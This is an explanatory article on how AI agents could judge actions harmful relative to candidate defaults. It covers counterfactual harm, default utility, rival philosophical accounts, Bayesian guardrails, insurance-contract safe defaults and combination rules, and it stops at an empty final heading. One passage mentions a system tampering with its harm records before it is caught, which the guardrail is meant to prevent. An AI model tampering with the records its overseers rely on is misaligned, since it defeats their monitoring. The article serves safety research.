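# Judging AI actions as harmful across a range of candidate defaults

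## Harm as a comparison with a default

In AI safety research, a harm-avoidance scheme has an artificial agent check whether a possible action would leave people worse off, and reject the action if it would. Most formal versions compare the action's result with a default. The default may be another action, such as doing nothing, or a level of well-being that the person could expect. People disagree about the right default, so one proposal has the agent test the action against each default in a set and combine the results. Designers would then not have to settle the disagreement in advance. They may still face it, though, because someone must choose the set, and an agent that must satisfy every default in a large set may have few permitted actions.

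### Avoiding harm without a full account of values

Designers usually give an agent an objective, a score that it tries to maximize. The agent has no reason to protect anything that the objective leaves out. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, designers commonly fill these gaps by hand with constraints and penalties. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that this practice is unlikely to scale to more advanced systems in more complex environments, and looks for a general principle in the spirit of "do no harm". An older proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), would limit the AI's overall effect on the world instead of specifying in detail what makes its goals safe. Many otherwise unsafe goals would then be safe even for a very powerful system. But a limit on all change also blocks welcome change, so the paper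 looks for loopholes that let useful work through.

A harm check requires designers to tell the system what makes a person better or worse off, but not what the agent ought to achieve or how to rank every possible future. This leaves them less to specify, though the reduction is easy to overstate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts events and a guardrail that decides whether to release each forecast. The designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language instead of defining harm mathematically. The guardrail withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the probability of that event too far above what it would be if no forecast were released. Bengio and colleagues concede that describing the event well enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem,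 though they think an imperfect description serves their purpose.

Regulation is another reason to define harm formally. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI act. They argue that people apply such words using an informal understanding that autonomous systems lack, so the systems need a formal definition.

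### Why "worse off" needs a point of comparison

Whether a surgeon harmed a patient depends on what the outcome is compared with. A patient who survives an operation with a limp is worse off than before the illness but better off than dead.

Theoretical work on AI agents often measures performance against the best that any agent could achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. Their baseline is therefore the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and they treat anything below it as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, so the result is detrimental, but it isn't catastrophic. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe also has a default, which is silence. They note that this works only where silence is the conservative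 option, and that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default action or policy.

In philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account of harm applies this idea to individual people. Under this account, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. This is difficult to judge because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

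### Causal models and the treatment example

A causal model supplies the missing alternative. It consists of variables linked by equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes. Some causes are background factors that the model takes as given, such as a patient's genes. To find out what an action would do, an analyst replaces the action variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes every variable that depends on it. To find out what would have happened to a particular person under a different action, the analyst first uses the actual outcome to infer that person's background factors, then holds those factors fixed, changes the action and recomputes.

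Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example that shows why this comparison matters. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so overall survival is 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is also 80%. An agent that looks only at survival rates cannot tell the treatments apart, yet Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, which never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

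Their model gives each patient three independent traits:

- Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

Untreated patients survive if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant. Patients on treatment 2 survive if they are not allergic. These three traits give eight types of patient.

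| Robust | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Share of patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24% | lives | lives | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4% | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16% | dies | dies | lives |
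| no | no | yes | 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24% | dies | lives | lives |

Relative to no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because no patient in the table would live untreated but die on treatment 1. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those in the two rows who would live untreated but die on treatment 2. This is less than the 20% whom treatment 2 kills, because half of the allergic patients would have died of the disease without treatment.

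### Counterfactual harm and a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the comparison into a formula. Let *a* be the action, *x* the context, *y* the outcome and *ā* the default action, and let *U* be a utility function, which scores how well off the person is. The harm is

harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that might have followed the default action and weights each by its probability given what actually happened. The term max{0, …} keeps the cases in which the person would have done better under the default and sets all others to zero.

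If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm to a patient who dies after treatment 2 is the chance that the patient would have lived untreated. The patient must have been allergic but may or may not have been robust, so that chance, and therefore the harm, is 0.5. One patient in five dies this way, so the expected harm of giving treatment 2, before the outcome is known, is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must have been both resistant and not robust, and would also have died untreated, so the harm is zero.

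Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm from the expected utility a second time, multiplied by a number λ that sets how averse to harm the agent should be. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favors treatment 1.

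Another example shows how aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never picks the clever trade, however risk-averse it is. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it cannot distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone never reduces Alice's expected return. When λ, the weight on harm, is low, it gambles at the full multiple of 20, and when λ is above roughly 12, it takes the certain $10. A harm term therefore makes an agent cautious only if its weight is set high enough.

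More recent work on AI agents uses the same kind of comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the proportion of individuals for whom an action that is better on average turns out worse than another action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm relative to a baseline decision and shows that an observer can approximately infer from an AI's behavior how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause.

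### Individuals or averages

All of these measures compare two outcomes for the same individual, but some statisticians would compare averages instead. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call the individual comparison counterfactual harm and the average one interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm if it lowers the expected utility of patients with the same relevant features. By this standard treatment 2 is harmless, since it raises survival from 50% to 80%. Sarvet and Stensrud think the average is closer to how medicine works. A doctor meets the standard of due care by prescribing a drug that trials have found no worse than the usual one, even if some patients would have done better on the usual one.

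The average also has the practical advantage that a randomized trial can measure it. No trial gives the same patient both treatments, so counterfactual harm cannot be calculated from survival rates alone. The 10% for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. With the same survival rates, the figure would be 20% if every allergic patient were also robust, and zero if none were. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) cites a real lung cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients on the new drug combination had severe adverse events, against 65.8% in the placebo group. Those rates are compatible with anything from 1.4% to 34.2% of patients having a severe event on the combination that they would have avoided on placebo.

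Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise the logical objection that counterfactual comparisons can run in a circle. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from death to a cure without side effects. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A doctor who starts with no treatment and switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment for most patients. Interventionist harm produces no such circle, because the average rank is 3.5 for all three options. The objection applies to measures that count how many people lose and ignore how much. The formula of Richens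 and colleagues takes the size of a loss into account, and benefit minus harm equals a difference in averages, which cannot run in a circle. However, a scheme that counts the people harmed relative to one default after another is still open to the objection.

Researchers disagree about how often the choice of measure would change a decision. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that people who accept counterfactual reasoning about harm and people who reject it will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The two treatments seem to fall outside that claim, because their averages are equal and only someone who gives extra weight to counterfactual harm has a reason to prefer treatment 1.

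### A default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also work with causal models, but their default is a level of well-being, the default utility. Their definition gives a yes-or-no answer about something that has already happened. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility.
- H2: there is an alternative action such that doing what the agent did, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

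Strict harm also requires H3, which holds when the outcome that would really have followed the alternative is at least as good as the actual one.

In H2, "caused" has a technical meaning that lets one hold some other variables at their actual values while asking what the alternative would have led to. Beckers and colleagues need this for cases in which a second threat would have done the harm if the first had not. For example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so on a plain comparison the heart attack did him no harm. Holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him gives the expected answer, that the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues instead handle such cases by restricting the comparison to chosen causal paths.

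H3 matters when harm prevents something worse. A self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If the default is that Bob stays unhurt, the car harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him if its only alternative was to hit the stationary car. Bob insists that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If he is right, alerting him was another alternative, and the harm is strict.

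A default utility need not be the utility of any particular action. In the conference version of the paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medication to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero because the doctor followed them, but comparing the outcome with a default utility can still show harm. Richens and colleagues reply that no one has to choose that default action. H2 also allows the better outcome to come from any available alternative, which the two teams have argued about.

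### Same facts, opposite verdicts

Both teams use a story about golf clubs to show how harm depends on the default. In Richens and colleagues' version, Alice could give Bob a set of clubs, which would please him, but decides not to. If she owes him nothing, the natural default is that she keeps the clubs, and she does no harm. If she is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has paid in advance, the natural default is that she hands the clubs over, and the harm is 1, the full value of the clubs to Bob. Bob's utility function and the causal model are the same in both stories. The model has a single equation, under which Bob has clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him.

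Beckers and colleagues add the example of a diner who thinks about tipping the waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, a reasonable default utility includes the tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. The causal structure is the same in European countries where nobody expects a tip, but the default utility there leaves it out, so the diner has done no harm.

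Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of their definition. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, for instance over whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm. They give no general method for choosing a default, and neither do Richens and colleagues, who leave the choice to the practitioner. This is awkward for somebody building an AI system, because the formulas are precise but do not supply the default, and choosing one requires a judgment about what people owe one another.

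### Several defaults at once

The treatment example is just as sensitive to the choice of default. If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 is no longer harmless. It harms the 16% of patients who are resistant to it, not robust and not allergic, since they die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The same three researchers call this highly problematic in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They suggest allowing an interval of default utilities instead of a single value.

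Designers who cannot agree on one default could give the system all the plausible ones. Bengio and colleagues treat the meaning of their harmful event similarly. Their forecaster can use several interpretations of the designers' description at once, and if a forecast looks hazardous under one of them, the guardrail becomes more likely to withhold it.

A system that uses several candidate defaults needs a rule for cases in which they disagree. The any-default rule flags an action if it is harmful relative to at least one candidate, while the all-defaults rule flags it only if it is harmful relative to every candidate. If the candidates are no treatment and treatment 2, the any-default rule flags treatment 1 and the all-defaults rule does not, because treatment 1 is harmful relative to only one of them. The two rules are easy to confuse in conversation. Treating an action as "harmful only when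 robust", meaning only when the verdict holds under every default, is the all-defaults rule, which permits more actions. Designers who want a cautious system usually mean the any-default rule, under which a single unfavorable comparison is enough to stop the action.

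## Where the candidate defaults come from

Neither rule can be applied until someone has chosen the candidate defaults. Designers could include every action the agent might have taken, or only those that custom and professional codes treat as normal. They could also borrow comparisons philosophers have defended, estimate plausible defaults from data, or write the defaults into a contract before the agent starts work. Most of these methods were meant to find a single correct default, so they need some adapting to produce a set.

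### Every available action

The largest set contains everything that the agent could have done. With this set, designers don't have to choose among the options, and they can detect harm that narrower comparisons miss. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, so he appears to have done no harm if his action is compared only with what would have happened instead. But he could also have left Batman alone, and the full set includes that option.

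The full set of actions also includes every favor the agent could have done. Someone who keeps their golf clubs could have given them away, and keeping them is harmful relative to that option. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by first requiring the outcome to fall below the default utility, but a list of actions alone doesn't include that requirement.

For the treatment example, each cell below shows the share of patients who would die under the action in that row but would have lived under the default in that column.

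| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

Every row contains a figure above zero, so an any-default rule that tolerates no harm flags all three options. Every row also contains a zero, because no action is harmful relative to itself, so the all-defaults rule flags nothing. That rule never flags an action that is itself a candidate default. If designers exclude the action under review from the candidates, the all-defaults rule flags treatment 2 and the no-treatment option but clears treatment 1, which doctors prefer. The any-default rule still flags all three. Richens and colleagues mention taking the largest harm over all default actions but consider it undesirable in every example they explore.

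A shorter list of candidate defaults might keep the verdict on the tear gas and drop the one on the golf clubs. Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for someone, and that only some of the available acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on those questions. To shorten the list this way, a designer would need a way to work out which questions a situation raises.

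### The car that hits a fence

People can also disagree about which actions were available. In the self-driving car example, the car will hit the stationary vehicle within 8 seconds, but the manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take over after an alert. The manufacturer therefore limits the car to two options in such cases: doing nothing or steering into the safety fence. Bob insists there was a third option. The car could have alerted him, and he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and returned to his own after passing the obstacle.

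Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary vehicle. On the manufacturer's list, the only alternative is doing nothing, which would have left Bob with 0, so a plain comparison shows no harm. Bob's list also includes alerting him, which would have left him with 1 instead of 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. Under the any-default rule, the car's action is therefore harmful on Bob's list but not on the manufacturer's, even though both sides agree about how bad each injury is. In the causal model, they disagree about whether the variable for the car's action has two possible values or three. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this dispute, but offer their analysis as a way to state it precisely.

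Part of the disagreement is factual, since Bob may be overrating his driving. Suppose an alert would have saved him with probability *p* and otherwise led to the worse crash. The expected harm of steering into the fence, relative to alerting him, is then 0.5*p*. This is positive whenever *p* is above zero, even though alerting is better on average only if *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0.05 the harm is 0.025, so an any-default rule with no tolerance would flag steering into the fence, although an alert would have led to the worse crash 19 times in 20. A long list of options therefore needs either a threshold for harm or a test of whether an option was realistic.

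Who writes the list of candidate defaults also matters. Beckers and colleagues note that the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland have recommended making manufacturers, not drivers, legally responsible for crashes of self-driving cars. The company that limits the car's options would then also benefit from a short list. Hospitals could have a similar incentive. If an image-reading system misses an operable tumor and the patient dies, the family may compare the result with a human diagnosis. The hospital may answer that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy count.

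Adding the disputed option doesn't always settle whether an action was harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a case in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If no gentler rescue was possible, Veronica did not harm her. If one was possible, whether she harmed Betty still depends on the default utility. They think it quite defensible to set this at the utility of drowning, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty. They call for guidelines on which options and defaults are reasonable, and they know of no previous discussion of which defaults are reasonable.

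### Custom and professional standards

Custom and professional codes give a much shorter list. In medicine it might contain a placebo, the standard treatment and, for people with no duty of care, no treatment at all. Richens and colleagues use variations on the treatment example to argue that a question about harm usually implies one of these:

- Guidelines require treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. The implied default is treatment 1. A patient who dies untreated was not robust, and 60% of such patients would have survived on treatment 1, so the harm is 0.6.
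- A passing bystander with no duty of care gives nothing and the patient dies. The implied default is no treatment, so the harm is zero, although the failure to help may still be reprehensible.
- A doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. The guidelines make treatment 2 a tempting default, but Richens and colleagues think that the question is about the drug and not the doctor's duty. The implied default is therefore no treatment, and the harm is 0.5 as before.

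The doctor in the first case and the bystander do the same thing, but the doctor causes a harm of 0.6 and the bystander causes none, because their roles differ. A set that includes both no treatment and treatment 1 as candidate defaults loses this distinction, since the any-default rule then flags both people and the all-defaults rule flags neither. To preserve the distinction, the set would have to vary with the actor's role, and the role of an AI system is often unsettled. For example, some people would hold a medical chatbot to the standard of a doctor, and others to that of a well-read friend.

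When the default is to follow a code, nothing the code prescribes can count as harmful, as the example of the doctor who follows the guidelines shows. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman finds the same flaw in a default based on morality, under which people harm someone if they leave that person worse off than if they had met their obligations and done no more. For example, a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, and the rock injures the dog's shoulder. If the parent had a duty to throw the rock, then throwing it is the default, and the injury doesn't count as harm.

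Custom also changes with behavior. Beckers and colleagues imagine that Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy, Robin, new clubs every season. The default then plausibly includes the clubs, and Robin plausibly suffers harm in the first year without new clubs. An AI system that took its defaults from custom could likewise turn its own past favors into obligations.

Where practice varies, Richens and colleagues let the default be a policy that picks actions at random. If half of all doctors give nothing and half give treatment 1, treatment 2 harms 13% of patients relative to current practice, midway between the 10% and 16% in the table. The weighted rule gives the same figure with equal weights, so mixed practice can serve as one default instead of two.

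### Rival accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree about what "worse off" should be compared with, and designers could treat each of the main answers as a candidate:

- Historical: the person is worse off than before.
- Counterfactual: the person is worse off than if the agent had not done it. This is the most popular account.
- Threshold: the person is badly off, meaning below some decent level.
- Moral minimum: the person is worse off than if the agent had met its obligations and done no more.
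- Worse than nothing: the person is worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

The threshold need not be the same for everyone. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, describes a version with a separate acceptable level for each part of a person's well-being, such as health or friendship. Each level can also vary with the person's circumstances. He rejects this version because people can be harmed without ever being badly off. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. They observe that the default utility of Beckers and colleagues is also a level of this kind, except that it varies from case to case.

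The table shows the five accounts applied to cases from Immerman and Rabenberg, assuming that a choked man and an injured or neglected dog are badly off.

| Case | Historical | Counterfactual | Threshold | Moral minimum | Worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor slows a patient's decline but cannot stop it | harm | no harm | depends how ill the patient is | no harm | no harm |
| A man chokes someone whom he would otherwise have dismembered | harm | no harm | harm | harm | harm |
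| A thief takes $1,000 from a billionaire | harm | harm | no harm | harm | harm |
| A parent injures a dog to protect a toddler | harm | harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| An owner neglects a dog that he would otherwise have abused | harm | no harm | harm | harm | no harm |

With all five accounts as candidates, the any-default rule flags every case, including the doctor who is plainly helping, because one account's false alarm is enough to flag a case. The all-defaults rule flags none, not even the choking, because it misses any harm that even one account misses. But philosophers designed these cases to make the accounts disagree, so the accounts will agree more often in ordinary use.

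Immerman would object to treating the five defaults as equally plausible. He argues that a good default holds constant outside factors such as an illness, replaces the action with something neutral, and is consistent with people sometimes having a duty to do harm. He thinks these conditions lead to something very like the worse-than-nothing account. If he is right, the other four are mistakes, and including them would make the system less accurate without making it safer. But his account implies that neglect is not harm, however wrong it may be. It also needs a definition of doing nothing, since even breathing slightly reduces the oxygen for everybody else in the room. Immerman leaves open whether "nothing" means virtually nothing or anything that neither helps nor harms. Doing nothing is even harder to define for an agent that acts over time.

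Some of the disagreement is about what the default should measure. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a historical account, under which an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than before. On this account the doctor does no harm, because the disease causes the decline. Immerman objects to this type of account with the case of a passerby who pushes someone out of the path of a car, causing a skinned knee. The push makes the person worse off than before but saves a life, so Immerman denies that it is harmful. But Zhou is defining harm in some respect and Immerman is defining harm overall, so the skinned knee can be a harm in Zhou's sense without being one in Immerman's. A designer who took defaults from both would be mixing two different measures of harm.

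The list is also open-ended. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* argues that another account, based on negative influence on well-being, improves on the counterfactual and causal ones. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, had already concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved concepts should replace it.

### Accounts that accept either of two grounds

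A few philosophers have combined two comparisons in one definition. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) starts from a general formula in which a person suffers harm if and only if their welfare is below a threshold or below a comparative baseline. In Unruh's own version, people suffer harm if their lives contain ill-being, such as pain, or if they have less well-being than before. Only the second clause covers a brilliant professor who takes a drug and loses a few IQ points, because the professor is still well off but worse off than before. Only the first covers a case from *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2024), in which a woman takes a medication before she becomes pregnant and her child is born with a painful condition, because the child is badly off but has never been better off.

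This resembles the any-default rule with two candidates, except that Unruh classifies people's states, not the actions that caused them. She imagines a fairy who gives Cinderella a potion that greatly reduces a toothache without ending it. Cinderella is still in pain, and so in a harmed state, but it does not follow that the fairy harmed her. A system that blocked every action whose result met either clause would block the potion. In a similar case from Rabenberg, a magician replaces a torn-off arm with one that hurts when its owner raises it. A usable check would also have to distinguish actions that cause a bad state from actions that only fail to remove all of it.

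Unruh also warns against adding up harms measured from different baselines. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Adding Ann's change of −10 to her current level of 5 gives −5. Bob also scores −5, because his welfare hasn't changed and his current level is −5. Unruh finds it very implausible that the two are equally badly harmed. A rule that takes a weighted average over historical and threshold defaults has the same problem.

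Lukas Meyer's disjunctive notion of harm is an earlier combination. Roughly, as Unruh describes it, one ground is that the agent caused a harm, with some qualifications, and the other, comparative ground is that the person would otherwise have been better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* argue that a disjunctive notion fits tort law. If an act makes people worse off but leaves them above the threshold, the comparative ground still supplies the standard for restitution. The notes add that many versions of the disjunctive view may be plausible, which makes it harder to find a ready-made set.

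Unruh objects that Meyer's two grounds can still miss a clear case of harm. A careful lorry driver runs over a child who has jumped into the road, and if he had not hit the child, the lorry behind would have. The first ground does not apply because he could not avoid causing harm and did all he could to minimize it. The second does not apply because the child would have been no better off otherwise. Yet he surely harmed the child, even if he may not be to blame.

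*Unruh's Hybrid Account of Harm* (2023) raises two problems for her account, one about killing and death and another about causing temporarily low or high welfare. Any harm check needs to handle death, but if the dead have no level of welfare, neither of her clauses clearly applies to a painless killing. Her account also implies that if Ann stops Bob from buying what would have been the winning lottery ticket, she doesn't harm him, because he is neither badly off nor worse off than before. Unruh thinks this is correct and that what Ann did may be objectionable for other reasons. A designer who disagreed would have to add the counterfactual default, which would bring in the problem of the golf clubs.

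### Defaults learned from data

Data could be used to decide which candidate defaults are plausible enough to keep. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a method of this kind for theories about how the world works rather than for defaults. It describes a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well, one of whom is right. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right member sees. If the system instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true probability.

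Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method needs a cut-off, α. The system ranks the theories by their probability given the data and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With α = 0.2, the system keeps only the first two, because the third theory's 15% is less than 0.2 × 95% = 19%. With α = 0.1, it also keeps the third. The system then rejects an action if any remaining theory gives it too high a probability of harm, much as the any-default rule does with defaults.

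Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the initial probability the system gave the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set. The required α can be very small. If the true theory started at 5% and the designers want 90% confidence, α must be below 0.005, and all four theories in the example would stay in the set.

One test of the method used a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 1, the system rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, the set of candidates was larger and the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but it earned little.

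To apply this to defaults, the system would need evidence about which default is right. It can learn what treatments do by observing patients, but not whether a doctor should compare them with a placebo or with standard care. For that, the evidence would have to be human judgments about harm. Bengio and colleagues allow for something similar by assuming that the probabilities also cover ambiguity about what "harm" means.

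Keeping several candidates helps when past data cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that harm has occurred with the theory that someone has recorded harm. The two agree until the recording fails, and if α is small enough, both very probably stay in the set until then. The system can therefore avoid tampering with the records even before it has seen an example of tampering. Similarly, two defaults that have agreed in every case so far could both stay in the set until they give different results in a new case.

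Real disagreement among experts is harder to handle. Suppose two defaults give different verdicts in 100 cases, and the experts side with the first in 60 and the second in 40. If the system assumes that one default is correct and that experts misapply it 10% of the time, the evidence favors the first by 9 to the power of 20, or about 10 billion billion to one. Almost any cut-off would then remove the second, although it matches 40% of the judgments. The calculation treats a difference in values as a series of mistakes. The guarantee has the same limitation, because it protects a true theory and there may be no true default. Designers who want to preserve disagreement could instead keep every default that matches some minimum share of the judgments, but they would have to choose the share and the experts.

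### Defaults fixed in advance

All of these methods leave room for someone to pick a convenient default after seeing the result. Chen (2026) deals with this in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* by writing the default into an insurance contract. Each action with outside effects has a safe default, the action that commits the agent to least while preserving the intent. For example, the safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the safe default for paying an invoice is drafting the payment for approval. The operator cannot change these defaults after seeing what an action will cost.

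An action's toll is the risk of loss if the agent takes it minus the risk if the agent takes the safe default, with negative results counted as zero. Before each action, the system compares a cautious estimate of the toll with what remains of a fixed budget. If the budget is 100 and a payment has an estimated toll of 30, the agent may make the payment, which leaves 70 in the budget. If the next payment has an estimated toll of 80, the system blocks it, replaces it with the safe default, or asks a human.

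*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) assigns a default to each of seven classes of action. Reading data, adding new records and making small payments are their own defaults, so their toll is zero. The default for a large payment is a draft for human approval. The contract's threshold between small and large payments therefore matters a great deal. Chen keeps it fixed however much of the budget remains, so that an operator with a large budget cannot pass off large refunds as small ones. Testing other thresholds is left to future work.

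A contract of this kind supplies one default for each action, although the parties could list several. For irreversible actions, Chen takes the highest toll across a range of models of the environment, but he uses the same default in all of them. He says that the toll is well defined only once the parties have fixed the default and several other choices, and that the scheme guarantees a limit on total tolls but not better outcomes. For example, leaving an urgent warning as a draft may be the wrong default, because not sending it could do more damage than sending it.

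Fixing the default early does not make it impartial. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a companion paper, treats operators as strategic and examines which extra clauses would stop them from manipulating what they deploy and report. The operator still commits to the list of actions and their safe defaults at the start, and the people those actions affect may have no say in it. In the fence example, the manufacturer had also settled the car's options before the crash, and Bob objected to what it left out.

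## Rules for combining the verdicts

Once designers have settled on a candidate set, the system still has to turn several comparisons into one decision. Let *D* be the candidate set and h(a, d) the expected harm of action *a* relative to default *d*. Any measure that takes one action and one default will do, including the formula of Richens and colleagues. Designers also choose a tolerance *t*, the amount of harm that the system accepts, which may be zero. The four main rules are:

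- Any-default rule: flag *a* if the largest h(a, d) over all *d* in *D* is above *t*.
- All-defaults rule: flag *a* if the smallest h(a, d) over all *d* in *D* is above *t*.
- Weighted rule: give each default a weight w(d), with weights that add up to 1, and flag *a* if Σ w(d) × h(a, d) is above *t*.
- Least-worst rule: choose the action whose largest h(a, d) is smallest.

The any-default, all-defaults and weighted rules judge each action separately, so any number of actions can pass, including none. The least-worst rule compares actions with one another and always picks something from a finite list. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (2018) makes the same point about choosing the decision with the highest gain, since a best option always exists among finitely many but may not exist among infinitely many. Because the least-worst rule has no tolerance, it picks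 an action even if every action does serious harm relative to some default.

Decision theorists have long used similar rules when they lack a single probability for each outcome. *Quantifying Harm* lists three and notes that they work for harm as well as for utility. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret looks at how far each action could fall short of the best action available, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Maximin expected utility takes a set of plausible probability distributions, finds each action's lowest expected utility across them, and picks the action for which this is highest. The least-worst rule treats uncertainty about the default in the same way that these three treat uncertainty about the facts.

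### Choosing a tolerance

Zero tolerance is impractical even for a cautious system, because almost every real action carries some small risk relative to some alternative. *Quantifying Harm* describes a manufacturer that must decide how fast its driverless cars should go. One trip in a million ends in a fatal crash at the speed limit, compared with one in two million at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000.

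If each speed serves as a default for the other, driving at the limit has an expected harm of about 0.5, because it kills one passenger in two million who would have survived at the lower speed. Driving slowly has an expected harm of about 0.1, because nearly everyone arrives a little later. An any-default rule with zero tolerance flags both speeds. With a tolerance of 0.2, it permits only the slower one, yet most people prefer to travel at the limit, even after learning the figures. The paper's proposed explanation is that people treat a chance of one in two million as zero. If the system does the same, the expected harm of driving at the limit falls to zero while that of driving slowly stays at 0.1, so a rule with zero tolerance permits only the faster speed. People can also give small risks too much weight, as many Americans did when they drove instead of flying after the September 11,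 2001 attacks.

The actions a tolerance permits also depend on the scale used to measure harm. Bengio and colleagues measure how much releasing a forecast raises the log-odds of the harmful event, which is the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as a rise from 1% to 2%, but the second adds ten times as much expected harm. Two teams with the same defaults and the same rule could therefore permit quite different actions if they use different scales.

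### What another candidate does

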